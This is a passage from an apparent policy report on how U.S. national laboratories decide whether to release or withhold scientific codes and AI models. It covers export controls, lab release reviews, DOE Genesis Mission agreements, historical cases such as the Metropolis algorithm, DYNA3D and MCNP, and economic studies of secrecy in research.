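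Export law largely exempts publicly available work, which is the main relief for researchers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that they may freely share public information and software that arise solely from fundamental research, though sharing with embargoed countries needs separate approval. Until the lab releases software as open source, it treats that software as export-controlled technical data. Uploading a program can therefore change its legal status even if the program itself stays the same. Export law places few restrictions on the program afterwards, so the lab has to catch any problem before the upload.

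ITAR requires government approval before anyone puts controlled technical data in the public domain, so a lab can't make military data exempt from export controls by posting them online.

The exemption is based on National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), a presidential directive from 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify the work if national security requires control. The directive also allows other restrictions where a statute provides them, so export controls can still apply.

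Berkeley Lab goes further than the directive requires. The University of California runs the lab, and under the university's policies the lab generally refuses research that comes with limits on publication. The lab director or the university president's office can grant exceptions, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

NSDD-189 fits machine learning less well than it fits the physics papers of the 1980s. It separates research, which is open, from product development, which often isn't. A paper about a centrifuge didn't give readers a working centrifuge, but the code and weights that let other scientists check a paper on the metal surrogate are also the finished tool. The directive's test is whether researchers ordinarily publish results of this kind, which doesn't measure how much a rival could do with them.

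### One code through Livermore's review

DOE Order 241.1B requires labs to check scientific and technical information for classified, export-controlled, proprietary and personal material before releasing it. Suppose, for example, that Livermore has trained the metal surrogate on steel and aluminium and wants to release it as open source. The developers submit it to an internal system called eSoftware, where, according to Lee, four reviewers consider it.

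One reviewer is a derivative classifier, an employee with the authority to decide whether material is classified by comparing it with existing guidance. For the surrogate, the classifier would most obviously check the example inputs and the range of pressures the model covers, because a range chosen to match a warhead could reveal something sensitive even if the code is ordinary. The funding directorate, the part of the lab that paid for the work, also reviews it and can presumably object if the program is unfinished or too close to something sensitive. The Innovation and Partnerships Office handles licensing, so it would need to know whether a company has rights in the surrogate or would pay for it. The remaining reviewer is the Office of Classification and Export Control.

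The lab wants this review done before developers put anything on GitHub, the commercial site where it publishes its code. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *FAQ* applies the rule even to private repositories, since the files sit on GitHub's servers. Developers may not put classified, export-controlled, personal or vendor-proprietary information there at all, or two kinds of sensitive but unclassified government information, one of them specifically nuclear. An approved program gets a release number and an open-source licence, and the lab asks developers to list it in DOE CODE. Nearly 700 Livermore packages are now available to outside users.

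Later contributions need review too. This rule is sensible for ordinary software and more important for models, because retraining can change what a model does without changing its code. If the developers retrained the surrogate on uranium, the source files might stay the same.

Four versions of the surrogate would probably run into quite different obstacles:

| Version of the metal surrogate | Main obstacle to open release |
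|---|---|
| Steel, from published data, with DOE funding only | Two weeks' notice to the funding programme, then the lab's review |
| Steel, developed with a car maker | The car maker's authorisation, and possibly years of protection for joint results |
| Armour, from technical data under ITAR | Government approval before publication |
| Plutonium under weapon conditions | Restricted Data, so no release |

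The procedure works best for things that somebody has already decided to protect. A derivative classifier applies earlier decisions rather than making new ones, and an export-control officer works from lists of controlled items. Neither the poster nor the FAQ includes any estimate of how much a foreign programme would gain from a tool or how soon it could build its own, though the lab's internal guidance may go further. All four reviewers could do their jobs correctly and still approve a capability that is too new to be on any list.

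### A dispute over who can approve a paper

Even for ordinary papers, officials don't always agree on who may approve a release. In February 2024, someone complained to the DOE Inspector General's hotline that the weapons labs were publishing research in violation of ITAR and two DOE orders. The Inspector General's staff examined three publications from Los Alamos and one from Livermore. In their 2025 report, *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations*, they concluded that the evidence did not bear out the complaint.

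Los Alamos found ITAR information in all three of its papers and lawfully published them under an exemption. ITAR exempts technical data if the responsible agency, or a Pentagon office that reviews publications, has approved its release. Los Alamos sent the papers to the Pentagon office, which approved them. Livermore didn't need the exemption because its reviewers, including its classification and export-control offices, found nothing controlled in the lab's article.

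However, officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons labs, doubted that the labs should send the papers to the Pentagon office. That office looks for national security concerns, and in the officials' view it has no authority to interpret ITAR or decide whether a paper contains ITAR information. The officials had advised the labs to use the State Department office that administers the rules. Lab staff answered that the regulation entitles them to use the exemption. The officials had issued no formal guidance, and said they could advise the contractors but not order them to use a particular process.

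The inspectors thought the labs' practice might be allowed but saw a risk that papers were passing a review designed for a different question. They recommended asking the State Department for an official opinion, and the agency's management agreed to help the two labs' field offices submit requests by the end of 2025.

The labs also seem to differ in how often they seek outside review. Livermore sent the Pentagon office 96 of its 1,202 publications in fiscal year 2024, or 8%. Los Alamos sent 94 of 12,263 in 2024, or under 1%. The two labs do different research and may count publications differently, which could explain part of this tenfold gap.

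Four papers are far too few to show how often lab reviews go wrong, and the sample includes no models or datasets. The disagreement is more worrying than the original complaint, because these rules have covered technical papers for decades and the labs and their overseers still couldn't agree on who may approve one. Labs have much less precedent for reviewing model weights.

### Export control of AI models

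The Commerce Department tried to write a rule specifically for model weights in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly dealt with advanced chips, also created export category 4E091. According to the Federal Register summary, this control covered only certain advanced closed-weight models with both civilian and military uses. It applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to JD Supra, a threshold only the very largest models could reach.

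Commerce exempted published weights from the rule, stating that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because a rival has little reason to steal a model worse than one it can download. The decision rule leads to the same answer.

Few lab models would have come near the threshold of 10^26 operations. The metal surrogate would need a tiny fraction of that, and a version for plutonium would need no more than a version for steel. The amount of computation may roughly indicate what a general language model can do, but it is nearly useless for judging a small scientific model, whose danger depends on its subject and data.

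Compliance with the control was due from 15 May 2025, but by then the Commerce Department had abandoned the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that Commerce formally removed category 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about chips. Weights no longer have their own export category, although a model that embodies controlled technology could presumably still fall under an older one.

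Between those two dates, Commerce used its general powers to restrict two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A letter dated 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use them, including foreign people in the United States and its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. But Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

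Two weeks later Commerce allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. Its second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. At the end of June the department withdrew the controls entirely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the change to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

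The legal basis matters to a lab deciding when a capability is important enough to restrict. Commerce relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The Act doesn't define "foundational", but officials who identify such technologies must consider whether foreign countries are developing them, how controls would affect research in the United States, and whether controls would actually limit their spread. These considerations are close to T (the exclusivity period) and c (the yearly cost of withholding) in the decision rule. The Act describes an interagency process for weighing them. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a congressional committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't required it.

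Commerce also used its power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, it has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner was new. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely isn't an export. A bill in Congress would give it a power over remote access that it assumed it already had when it sent the letter. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

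The episode was short and didn't involve a national lab, but the same reasoning could apply to one. Labs employ foreign scientists and host thousands of visiting researchers. If remote access to a controlled model is an export, a lab that offers such a model as a hosted service would need to know every user's nationality and get licences for some of them. If the lab lawfully published the weights instead, the Commerce rules would no longer apply, because they don't cover published technology. Hosting a model could therefore carry a heavier legal burden than publishing it, even though hosting is safer for security.

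### Ownership and secrecy in the Genesis Mission

DOE's Genesis Mission, which includes plans for open models, brings companies' data and software into joint projects with the labs. This makes it harder to say who owns a model and who may publish it. Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), started the programme in November 2025. It requires the Secretary of Energy to set clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, including for innovations from AI-directed experiments. Partnerships must preserve the security of federal research assets and maximise public benefit, but the order doesn't explain what to do when those two aims conflict.

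DOE's sample agreements from July 2026 use the term "AI artifact" for datasets, code, prompts, test results and models, and they explicitly name weights, which the older contract clause doesn't. Each party owns what it develops alone, and both own what they develop together. For a model adapted from an existing one, a template offers three choices. The party that did the training can own the new weights, the parties can own them jointly, or the lab can own the architecture and training code while the company owns the weights.

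A lab that accepts the last arrangement may later be able to publish everything except what outsiders most want. The templates also do not completely settle the question about weights, because anything the lab itself generates stays under its own contract with DOE, and therefore under clause 970.5227-2.

DOE offers the company a choice between open and proprietary terms. Under the open terms, the government gets unlimited rights in all data the company delivers, and DOE encourages publication. One template for working with a lab also commits both sides to releasing the data, code and weights under an open-source licence once they are final. Under the proprietary terms, the company can withhold the project's curated data and models from the public for a set time, which is five years in the data-use template. It can also contribute trade secrets it developed at its own expense. The government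 may use these but can disclose them only for limited purposes, such as evaluation by a DOE lab. Even under the proprietary terms, some information stays public, including a summary report, general performance results and any data in published papers.

Openness is still the default in one respect, because the company must give a written reason for closing a model. Before signing, it must submit a plan that identifies which software, data and models it will release as open source and justifies any departure from the standard definition.

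The proprietary terms also restrict foreign access. For two years after the project ends, the company needs DOE's approval before it shares non-public data with a foreign-controlled organisation. For organisations controlled by certain countries, including China and Russia, the restriction has no end date. Neither restriction applies to a free licence to the general public, so, as with the contract clause, a company can find it easier to release something to everyone than to share it with one foreign partner.

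Security therefore depends on a separate check in the data-use template. Before the parties release a model that could help someone design a pathogen, make a chemical weapon or attack critical infrastructure, they have to test it by trying to misuse it and then write a safety assessment. They may limit access to "high-risk" systems or withhold them. The template defines these as systems whose misuse or failure could materially affect safety, security, critical infrastructure, biosafety or national security.

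This is closer to a judgement about capability than anything in Livermore's public instructions. But the template doesn't define "materially", and a broad reading would cover much of what the labs make. It also leaves the assessment to the parties. A company that wants to sell the model could have a commercial reason to find it safe enough to deploy but too risky to publish.

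## What happened to earlier algorithms and codes that labs released or withheld

Labs were deciding whether to publish powerful software decades before they trained neural networks, and the results of some of those decisions are now visible. Los Alamos published a simulation method from its hydrogen bomb years, and scientists in many fields now use it. British intelligence kept an encryption method secret until long after outsiders had discovered it independently. Between these extremes, labs gave some codes away and licensed others. Livermore gave one away for a decade, then stopped.

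### The Metropolis algorithm

The Monte Carlo method estimates a quantity by running many random trials. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of it in 1946, while recovering from an illness and playing solitaire. He couldn't easily calculate the chance of winning a game, but he could play a hundred games and count the wins. To apply the method to neutrons in a bomb, a computer follows a sample of neutrons one at a time, using random numbers to determine when each one hits a nucleus and what happens next. According to *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (Sood, Forster and colleagues, 2021), Los Alamos ran its first such calculations in the spring of 1948 on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Ulam and the physicist Nicholas Metropolis published the method in a statistics journal in 1949.

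Los Alamos scientists were already used to separating a method from its secret application. In December 1945 they used ENIAC to study how much tritium was needed to ignite a hydrogen bomb, and they simplified the calculation to lower its classification. Two months later the Army revealed ENIAC to the public.

Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953), in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, applied random sampling to a different problem, predicting the properties of a substance from the forces between its particles. In principle, a computer could average over random arrangements of the particles, weighting each by how likely it is. But with more than a few particles, nearly every random arrangement is so unlikely that it adds almost nothing to the average.

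Their algorithm samples mostly the likely arrangements instead. The computer starts from one arrangement and proposes a small random move of one particle. It accepts any move that lowers the energy, and it accepts a move that raises the energy by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/θ), where θ is the temperature in units of energy. A move that raises the energy by θ therefore has about a 37% chance of being accepted. When the computer rejects a move, it counts the old arrangement again. After enough steps, it visits each arrangement about as often as that arrangement would occur in nature, so a plain average over the visits gives the right answer.

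*Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm* (Gubernatis, 2005) places the algorithm's origins inside the weapons programme. Three of its authors, Edward Teller and Marshall and Arianna Rosenbluth, were working on the hydrogen bomb, and the lab wanted to see how its new computer, the MANIAC, handled other kinds of problem. But the algorithm contains nothing about weapons, and the authors tried it on flat disks that can't overlap, a simple model of melting. Gubernatis mentions no argument over whether to publish.

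None of the five authors used the algorithm again. They knew it was general, since the paper's first sentence offers a method for any substance made of interacting particles, but its wider use depended on other people. A few years later a researcher named Wood connected it with the mathematics of Markov chains, and it became clear that the algorithm could sample almost any probability distribution. Particle physicists, polymer chemists and financial modellers began using it. Chen, writing for the American Physical Society, adds work on exoplanet orbits and COVID-19. By one count, 36,825 later works cite the paper. Siegel (2018), in *Two Influential Papers in the History of Computational Physics*, a talk for Argonne's supercomputing course, said that its impact took time and wasn't obvious at first.

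A release reviewer in 1953 could hardly have estimated any of this. In the decision rule, c (the yearly cost of withholding) would have been very large, and most of it would have fallen on people in fields that barely existed. Los Alamos would have lost something too, because modern descendants of the algorithm are as much as a million times more efficient for some problems, and much of that improvement presumably came from outside the lab.

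Publishing the paper in a journal also mattered. When the physicist John Kirkwood had doubts about the algorithm, Marshall Rosenbluth wrote a detailed proof but filed it only as an Atomic Energy Commission report. Decades later Gubernatis came across a reference to the report in an old bibliography. Rosenbluth had forgotten writing it and had worked out the proof again.

### DYNA3D

Livermore's DYNA3D is more like the metal surrogate, because it predicts how solid objects deform in violent impacts. It divides an object into small pieces, called elements, and calculates how they push on one another over very short time steps. John Hallquist, an engineer at the lab, developed it alone for a bomb dropped from low altitude that would hit the ground at about 40 metres per second. Benson (2007), in *The History of LS-DYNA*, recalls that no existing software could simulate such an impact in three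 dimensions.

The code had other uses after the bomb project ended. Livermore published a manual for it in 1976. In 1978, after France requested the source code, Livermore put the program in the public domain without restrictions. France already had nuclear weapons, so the request may not have seemed alarming, but the release made the program available to every other country too. The 1979 version included a library of material models, among them models of explosives.

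Engineers in Japan and Europe took an interest in Livermore's DYNA3D, and companies began asking whether they could sell their own versions. A lab attorney always sent a letter granting permission, although they didn't legally need it. Two companies' marketing then brought more attention to the free version. By 1988 Livermore had sent out about 600 tapes of DYNA3D and its sister programs. Hallquist had also advised about 60 companies and organisations on using DYNA3D, a practice that DOE policy encouraged at the time.

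Car makers used DYNA3D to simulate crashes. The first model of a whole vehicle, in 1986, had 3,439 elements, and by 2005 such models had over a million. Benson reports that Ford crashed 150 Mondeo prototypes over five years at about $250,000 each, and cites a conservative estimate that simulation could have replaced 30% of them, saving roughly $2.5 million a year. According to an undated description on Netlib's *DYNA3D* page, the program's users included design groups in more than 400 American companies.

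At the beginning of 1989 Hallquist left to found a company, LSTC, which developed a commercial version called LS-DYNA. Livermore then stopped putting new versions of DYNA3D in the public domain. Benson gives no reason for the change. The timing suggests that the lab was reacting to the loss of its main developer or to a new commercial competitor, rather than to a new security concern. However, Benson helped write the code and consults for LSTC, and the lab might give a different account.

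By then Livermore could restrict only its own future work. LSTC had the old code, as everyone did, but it also had Hallquist's know-how and his contacts at several hundred companies that needed support. Industry kept getting improvements but had to pay for them. Bostrom saw this risk in relying on openness that a developer may withdraw.

The harms of this release are harder to document than its benefits. Livermore wrote the impact code for weapons engineers, though it is also useful to car makers. Benson doesn't list who received the 600 tapes, and a foreign weapons programme that used one would have had no reason to disclose it.

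### MCNP and its open counterpart

In 1977 Los Alamos merged several programs descended from its earlier neutron calculations into one called MCNP, which follows neutrons, photons and other particles through any arrangement of materials. Engineers use it to design reactors and to check that stored nuclear fuel can't start a chain reaction, and medical physicists use it to calculate radiation doses. In 1983 the lab began distributing it internationally through what is now the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge.

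DOE's export rules for nuclear technology cover MCNP, so RSICC checks each applicant's citizenship, location and purpose. Each licence covers one person at one organisation for one approved use, according to Valentine's *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2023). Someone who changes employer has to register again and dispose of the old copy. The standard fee was $950, though nuclear engineering departments at American universities paid nothing. The program isn't scarce despite these conditions, as Valentine's 2024 update, under the same title, reports that over 26,000 copies have been distributed since 2010.

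Access to MCNP's source code is more restricted than access to its executable. In *How To Get The MCNP Code*, Los Alamos National Laboratory advises people who aren't US citizens to request only the executable, which runs but is hard to read or change. RSICC asks for a justification from anyone who wants the source, according to its *MCNP6.3* page. FedScoop reported that RSICC also set up a server that gives some users from sensitive countries executables but no source files. Know-how is partly restricted too, because Los Alamos admits only licence holders to its MCNP courses, according to its *Class Registration* page.

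In November 2001 an export-control office ordered the manual off all public websites. Los Alamos National Laboratory then split the next edition into three volumes. It published the theory volume and kept the user's and developer's guides for people with the licensed package. Manuals for the newest versions are public again, but the lab still withholds the guides to version 5, from 2003, and version 6.1, from 2013. Its *Theory & User Manuals* page keeps the old notice: "Further review may allow us to repost the manual someday." Nobody seems to have set a date or a condition for that review.

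In early 2011, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started writing an open alternative, OpenMC, from scratch. Romano and Forget say in *The OpenMC Monte Carlo particle transport code* that they wanted a program that was freely available, easy for researchers to extend, written in a modern programming language and able to run well on very large computers. They tested it on a published benchmark, a uranium metal assembly. In under ten minutes on a desktop computer, OpenMC calculated a result within 0.05% of the value for an exactly self-sustaining chain reaction.

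The group released OpenMC in December 2012, less than two years after starting. It was far from a full replacement for MCNP. In *OpenMC*, Romano, Horelik and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that it lacked the decades of user feedback behind MCNP. It had few of the techniques that concentrate computing effort on the particles that matter most, and it simulated only neutrons, while MCNP tracked 37 kinds of particle by 2013. OpenMC has since added photons and can work from engineers' design files, and people at several universities and laboratories contribute to it.

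| Layer | MCNP | OpenMC |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Public | Public |
| User manual | Public for the newest versions, licence holders only for some older ones | Public |
| Executable | Licence for one person, employer and purpose | Anyone |
| Source code | Licence plus a justification | Anyone, including outside contributors |
| Nuclear data | A standard file format | Originally the same format, so users could compare the two codes directly |

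Control did not prevent an open equivalent of the core program, and it may have encouraged one, since researchers who can't freely modify a code have a reason to write their own. The MIT group could work quickly because the theory had been public since 1949 and the benchmarks and data format already existed. DOE also helped, as MIT's library record for Romano and Forget (2013) lists it as a sponsor.

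The 35 years between MCNP and OpenMC are a poor measure of how long MCNP's capability stayed exclusive. Anyone who could get an MCNP licence had little need for a substitute, and other countries had their own codes, such as TRIPOLI in France and Serpent in Finland.

The licence lets the government know who has the program and gives it a say in what they do with it. Valentine states that RSICC has distributed more than 150,000 packages of all kinds "without issue", but also that the FBI, the DOE Inspector General and federal prosecutors have used its licence records to investigate customers. These statements can both be true if "issue" means a mistake by RSICC. The second is better evidence of what licensing achieves, because investigators would have no such records for OpenMC.

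In February 2024, DOE was considering whether to assert authority over past and current versions of SCALE, another nuclear code, although RSICC had already distributed more than 11,000 copies since 2010. A new rule could bind holders of those copies only where American law applies.

### LAMMPS and Spack

Metropolis and his colleagues chose random sampling partly because their computer was too slow to follow every particle's motion. Sandia's LAMMPS does follow that motion. It calculates the forces between atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats this millions of times. Sandia released the current version as open source in 2004. By 2011, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *LAMMPS supercomputer code developer earns special recognition*, people had downloaded it some 65,000 times and more than 1,000 journal articles had cited it. Downloads overstate the number of users, because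 one person may download many versions, but the articles show that many people used it for research.

Sandia benefited from releasing LAMMPS, counting over 100 significant contributions to the code. Oak Ridge, which wanted to use LAMMPS to test its next supercomputer, helped pay for a team from several institutions, led by a Sandia researcher, to adapt the program to graphics processors. Unlike DYNA3D, which was released into the public domain, LAMMPS uses the GNU General Public License. Anyone who distributes a modified version must share its source code, so a company can't build a closed product on it as LSTC did with DYNA3D.

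Livermore began developing Spack in 2013 to install scientific software on supercomputers. A program may need particular versions of dozens of libraries, and Spack works out which ones and installs them. It relies on a short recipe for each piece of software. People at other labs, universities and companies write many of these recipes, which saves Livermore from having to write all the ones it needs. Spack is an unusually clear case for release by a weapons lab, because Livermore gets this help and gives up almost nothing in exchange. Installing software more easily does not bring a rival closer to a weapon.

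### Public-key cryptography

If a lab successfully keeps an algorithm secret, there is no public record to study. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is a partial exception because it eventually published an account of what it had kept secret. GCHQ isn't a national laboratory in DOE's sense, but its mathematicians did government research for a security mission and faced the same choice about whether to release their work.

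Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ suggested that they might not need to. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces the idea to a wartime proposal from Bell Telephone's laboratories, in which the person receiving a call would add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver knew what the noise was and could subtract it.

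James Ellis proposed non-secret encryption in 1970 but had no practical way to do it with mathematics. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, soon after joining GCHQ. The receiver multiplies two prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the original primes, which take impractically long to work out if they are large enough. *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a tribute by the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, credits Ellis with the 1973 system. But *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, a GCHQ paper of the period, cites Ellis for the 1970 idea and Cocks for a note of November 1973.

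GCHQ kept all its work on non-secret encryption secret. Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that most scientists try to publish first because their work becomes valuable as it spreads, whereas cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know as little as possible about it.

Outsiders caught up quickly. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published a system based on prime numbers the following year. GCHQ was alone in having the idea for about six years and a working system for less than four. The open researchers continued despite some pressure. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing such work could break the arms-export rules, and Hellman took legal advice. According to NSA's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, most security protocols in regular use on the internet are now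 based on what Diffie and Hellman introduced.

GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, when it released Ellis's history a few days after he died. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* notes that Cocks's contribution had stayed secret for 24 years. For the last 20 of those years, secrecy could no longer protect the method, since anyone could read about it in a library. It may have protected something else, such as clues to what GCHQ was working on. If not, the agency lost credit and perhaps recruits without gaining anything in return.

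Around the time of the disclosure, Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* asked whether mathematics advances faster in secret or in universities. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from the idea to a practical system and the open researchers took about one, but GCHQ had only a few people on the problem and no reason to hurry, so this case gives little reason to think either is faster. Secrecy made a much larger difference to use, because banks and shops could adopt only the version they knew about.

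### How far a pattern holds

Labs tended to release general mathematics and tools, and to control codes and data close to the weapons mission. For example, they released the Metropolis algorithm, LAMMPS and Spack, while Los Alamos published MCNP's theory but required a license for the program.

DYNA3D and public-key cryptography are exceptions to the pattern of releasing general work and withholding mission-specific work. Livermore wrote DYNA3D for a bomb but gave the code away, including its explosives models. GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret, although it was pure number theory. GCHQ's decision is easier to explain, because its mission is to protect British messages and read other people's, so a general result about encryption was also a mission capability. Labs that develop machine learning may face this overlap more often than labs that wrote physics codes did,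 since a better way to train models could help with almost any mission.

Livermore's release of DYNA3D is harder to explain. The legal category probably matters more than the danger. MCNP calculates nuclear reactions, which DOE's export rules cover by subject, whereas DYNA3D calculates collisions. Another possible reason is that DYNA3D contains no weapon designs. The user supplies the shape and materials of the object, so Livermore could give away the program and keep its own designs secret. But MCNP works in the same way, and DOE controls it.

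The timing of these decisions also matters. DYNA3D spread during a decade when DOE wanted its staff to pass technology to industry. The MCNP manual came off the web two months after the September 11 attacks, though the physics in it had not changed, and the wider withdrawal of Los Alamos reports followed in 2002. A lab that follows precedent may be copying a decision that reflected the politics of a particular year.

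The older codes are an imperfect guide to trained models. A surrogate's weights contain some of the lab's knowledge about the material, which users of the older codes had to supply themselves. DYNA3D's history is therefore a better precedent for publishing a surrogate's training code than for publishing its weights.

### The cases nobody hears about

RSICC's collection holds more than 2,000 packages, and hardly any have a written history. People write about the codes that succeeded, so LAMMPS shows how much a release can achieve but is a poor guide to what a typical one does. Most released programs probably find a few users or none, in which case their benefits and harms are both small.

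Known cases of secrecy tend to make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because a capability that a lab has kept to itself for 50 years doesn't appear in any list of examples. Outsiders know about GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography because the agency disclosed it, and it probably wouldn't have done so if Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group hadn't already made the method public.

It is also hard to say what would have happened if a lab had decided differently. Without DYNA3D, car makers might have waited many years for a good crash code, or another group might have written one by 1985. Livermore was already developing another three-dimensional code when Hallquist began, although Benson thought it unsuitable for engineers. Unlike a single history, statistical studies can sometimes overcome this problem by comparing many similar projects that differed in how open they were.

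The GCHQ case is the closest to a comparison, because two groups made the same discovery and only one published it. Still, nobody knows what would have happened if GCHQ had published in 1973. Businesses and the governments whose messages GCHQ was trying to read might both have had secure electronic messages a few years sooner.

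## Economic studies of openness and secrecy in research

Economists have studied openness and secrecy through natural experiments, in which an outside event restricted or freed some research results and left similar ones alone. If the event had little to do with how promising the results were, the unaffected ones show roughly what would have happened to the others without it. The studies below that come closest to this ideal concern wartime patents, human genes and laboratory mice. They mostly measure follow-on work, meaning later research or products that build on a result.

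### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep a patent application secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts more than 11,000 of these orders during the war, about one for every 25 applications. The orders covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. While an order lasted, the inventor got no patent, had no right of appeal, and risked up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention.

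The process resembled a lab's release review. Patent examiners flagged applications related to defence, then technical staff from four agencies assessed them, and a single recommendation for secrecy was enough. One reviewer recalled asking whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war effort and whether the enemy could use the information. Lifting an order required all four agencies to agree, which could take two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. After the war the patent office cancelled nearly all the orders at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of 1945, most of them on nuclear energy.

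The reviewers picked out the more important inventions to keep secret, and secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. A simple comparison of secret and open patents would therefore mislead, so Gross used the mass cancellation of secrecy orders. An order on a 1940 application delayed the patent by about two and a half years, but an order on a 1945 application hardly delayed it. For each year, Gross measured the gap between secret and open patents in the same technical class, then examined how the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

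Among inventors without a wartime research contract, longer secrecy meant less follow-on work. Relative to open patents of the same class and year, their secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to ever be cited than those from 1940, which were kept secret longer. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents that other firms filed three or four years later. The difference fades after that, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on work without causing the inventions to be permanently forgotten.

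Secrecy also delayed products. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent there after the war. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small firms. Some firms may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents.

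The main weakness of Gross's study is that secret inventions from 1945 may have differed from those of 1940 in ways other than how long they stayed secret. Gross found little sign that the reviewers' standards had changed, and the result held after adjusting for the length of each patent and the firm's earlier record. The data also leave out any follow-on work from before 1947, when the Patent Office began printing citations on patents.

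Gross's most relevant finding for a national lab is probably that secret patents from firms with contracts from the government's wartime research office had no detectable loss of citations. The estimate makes a loss of 13 points unlikely, but not a loss of five. These contractors could ask for permission to disclose an invention, especially to military suppliers, so secrecy may prevent less follow-on work if the people most likely to build on a result can still get it. A weapons lab has a similar network of cleared partners, but it wouldn't include the car-safety engineers who want the metal surrogate. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which are the closest to a weapons lab's own work, because most stayed secret after 1945.

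Gross also checked whether the policy kept technology out of public view by tracking how often 1,143 new word stems from wartime patent titles appeared in the full text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, the use of stems from secret patents grew no faster than the use of the rest. It then jumped and stayed higher. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but it can't show what foreign intelligence services knew.

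### Celera's genes

Secrecy orders were an extreme restriction. A company racing to sequence the human genome imposed a much milder one, which still did measurable harm.

The public Human Genome Project posted each gene it sequenced on an open website within a day. Its private rival, Celera, published a draft genome in 2001 and then stopped sequencing, but it kept control of the genes that the public project hadn't yet sequenced. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them free for non-commercial research. Users couldn't pass the data on, however, and companies had to negotiate a licence to sell products based on them. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. Celera's control over a gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, and it was widely known in 2001 that this would happen by 2003.

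Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, tracked 1,682 Celera genes, about 6% of known human genes. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each other gene sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Part of this gap arose from differences between the genes rather than from Celera's terms. The public project had targeted genes of known medical value first, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so Celera's were less promising on average. To account for this, Williams also followed the same genes over time to see whether research increased once Celera lost control of them, and compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with 635 that it reached in 2003. Earlier publications didn't predict which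 group a gene would fall into, so the timing was close to random. Taking all the tests together, Williams concluded that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%.

The comparison between 2002 and 2003 also shows that some of the damage lasted after the restrictions ended. Once both groups were free, researchers published on them at about the same rate, but they still knew less about the traits linked to the group freed later. Williams couldn't rule out that one more year of restriction had permanently set research back by a full year.

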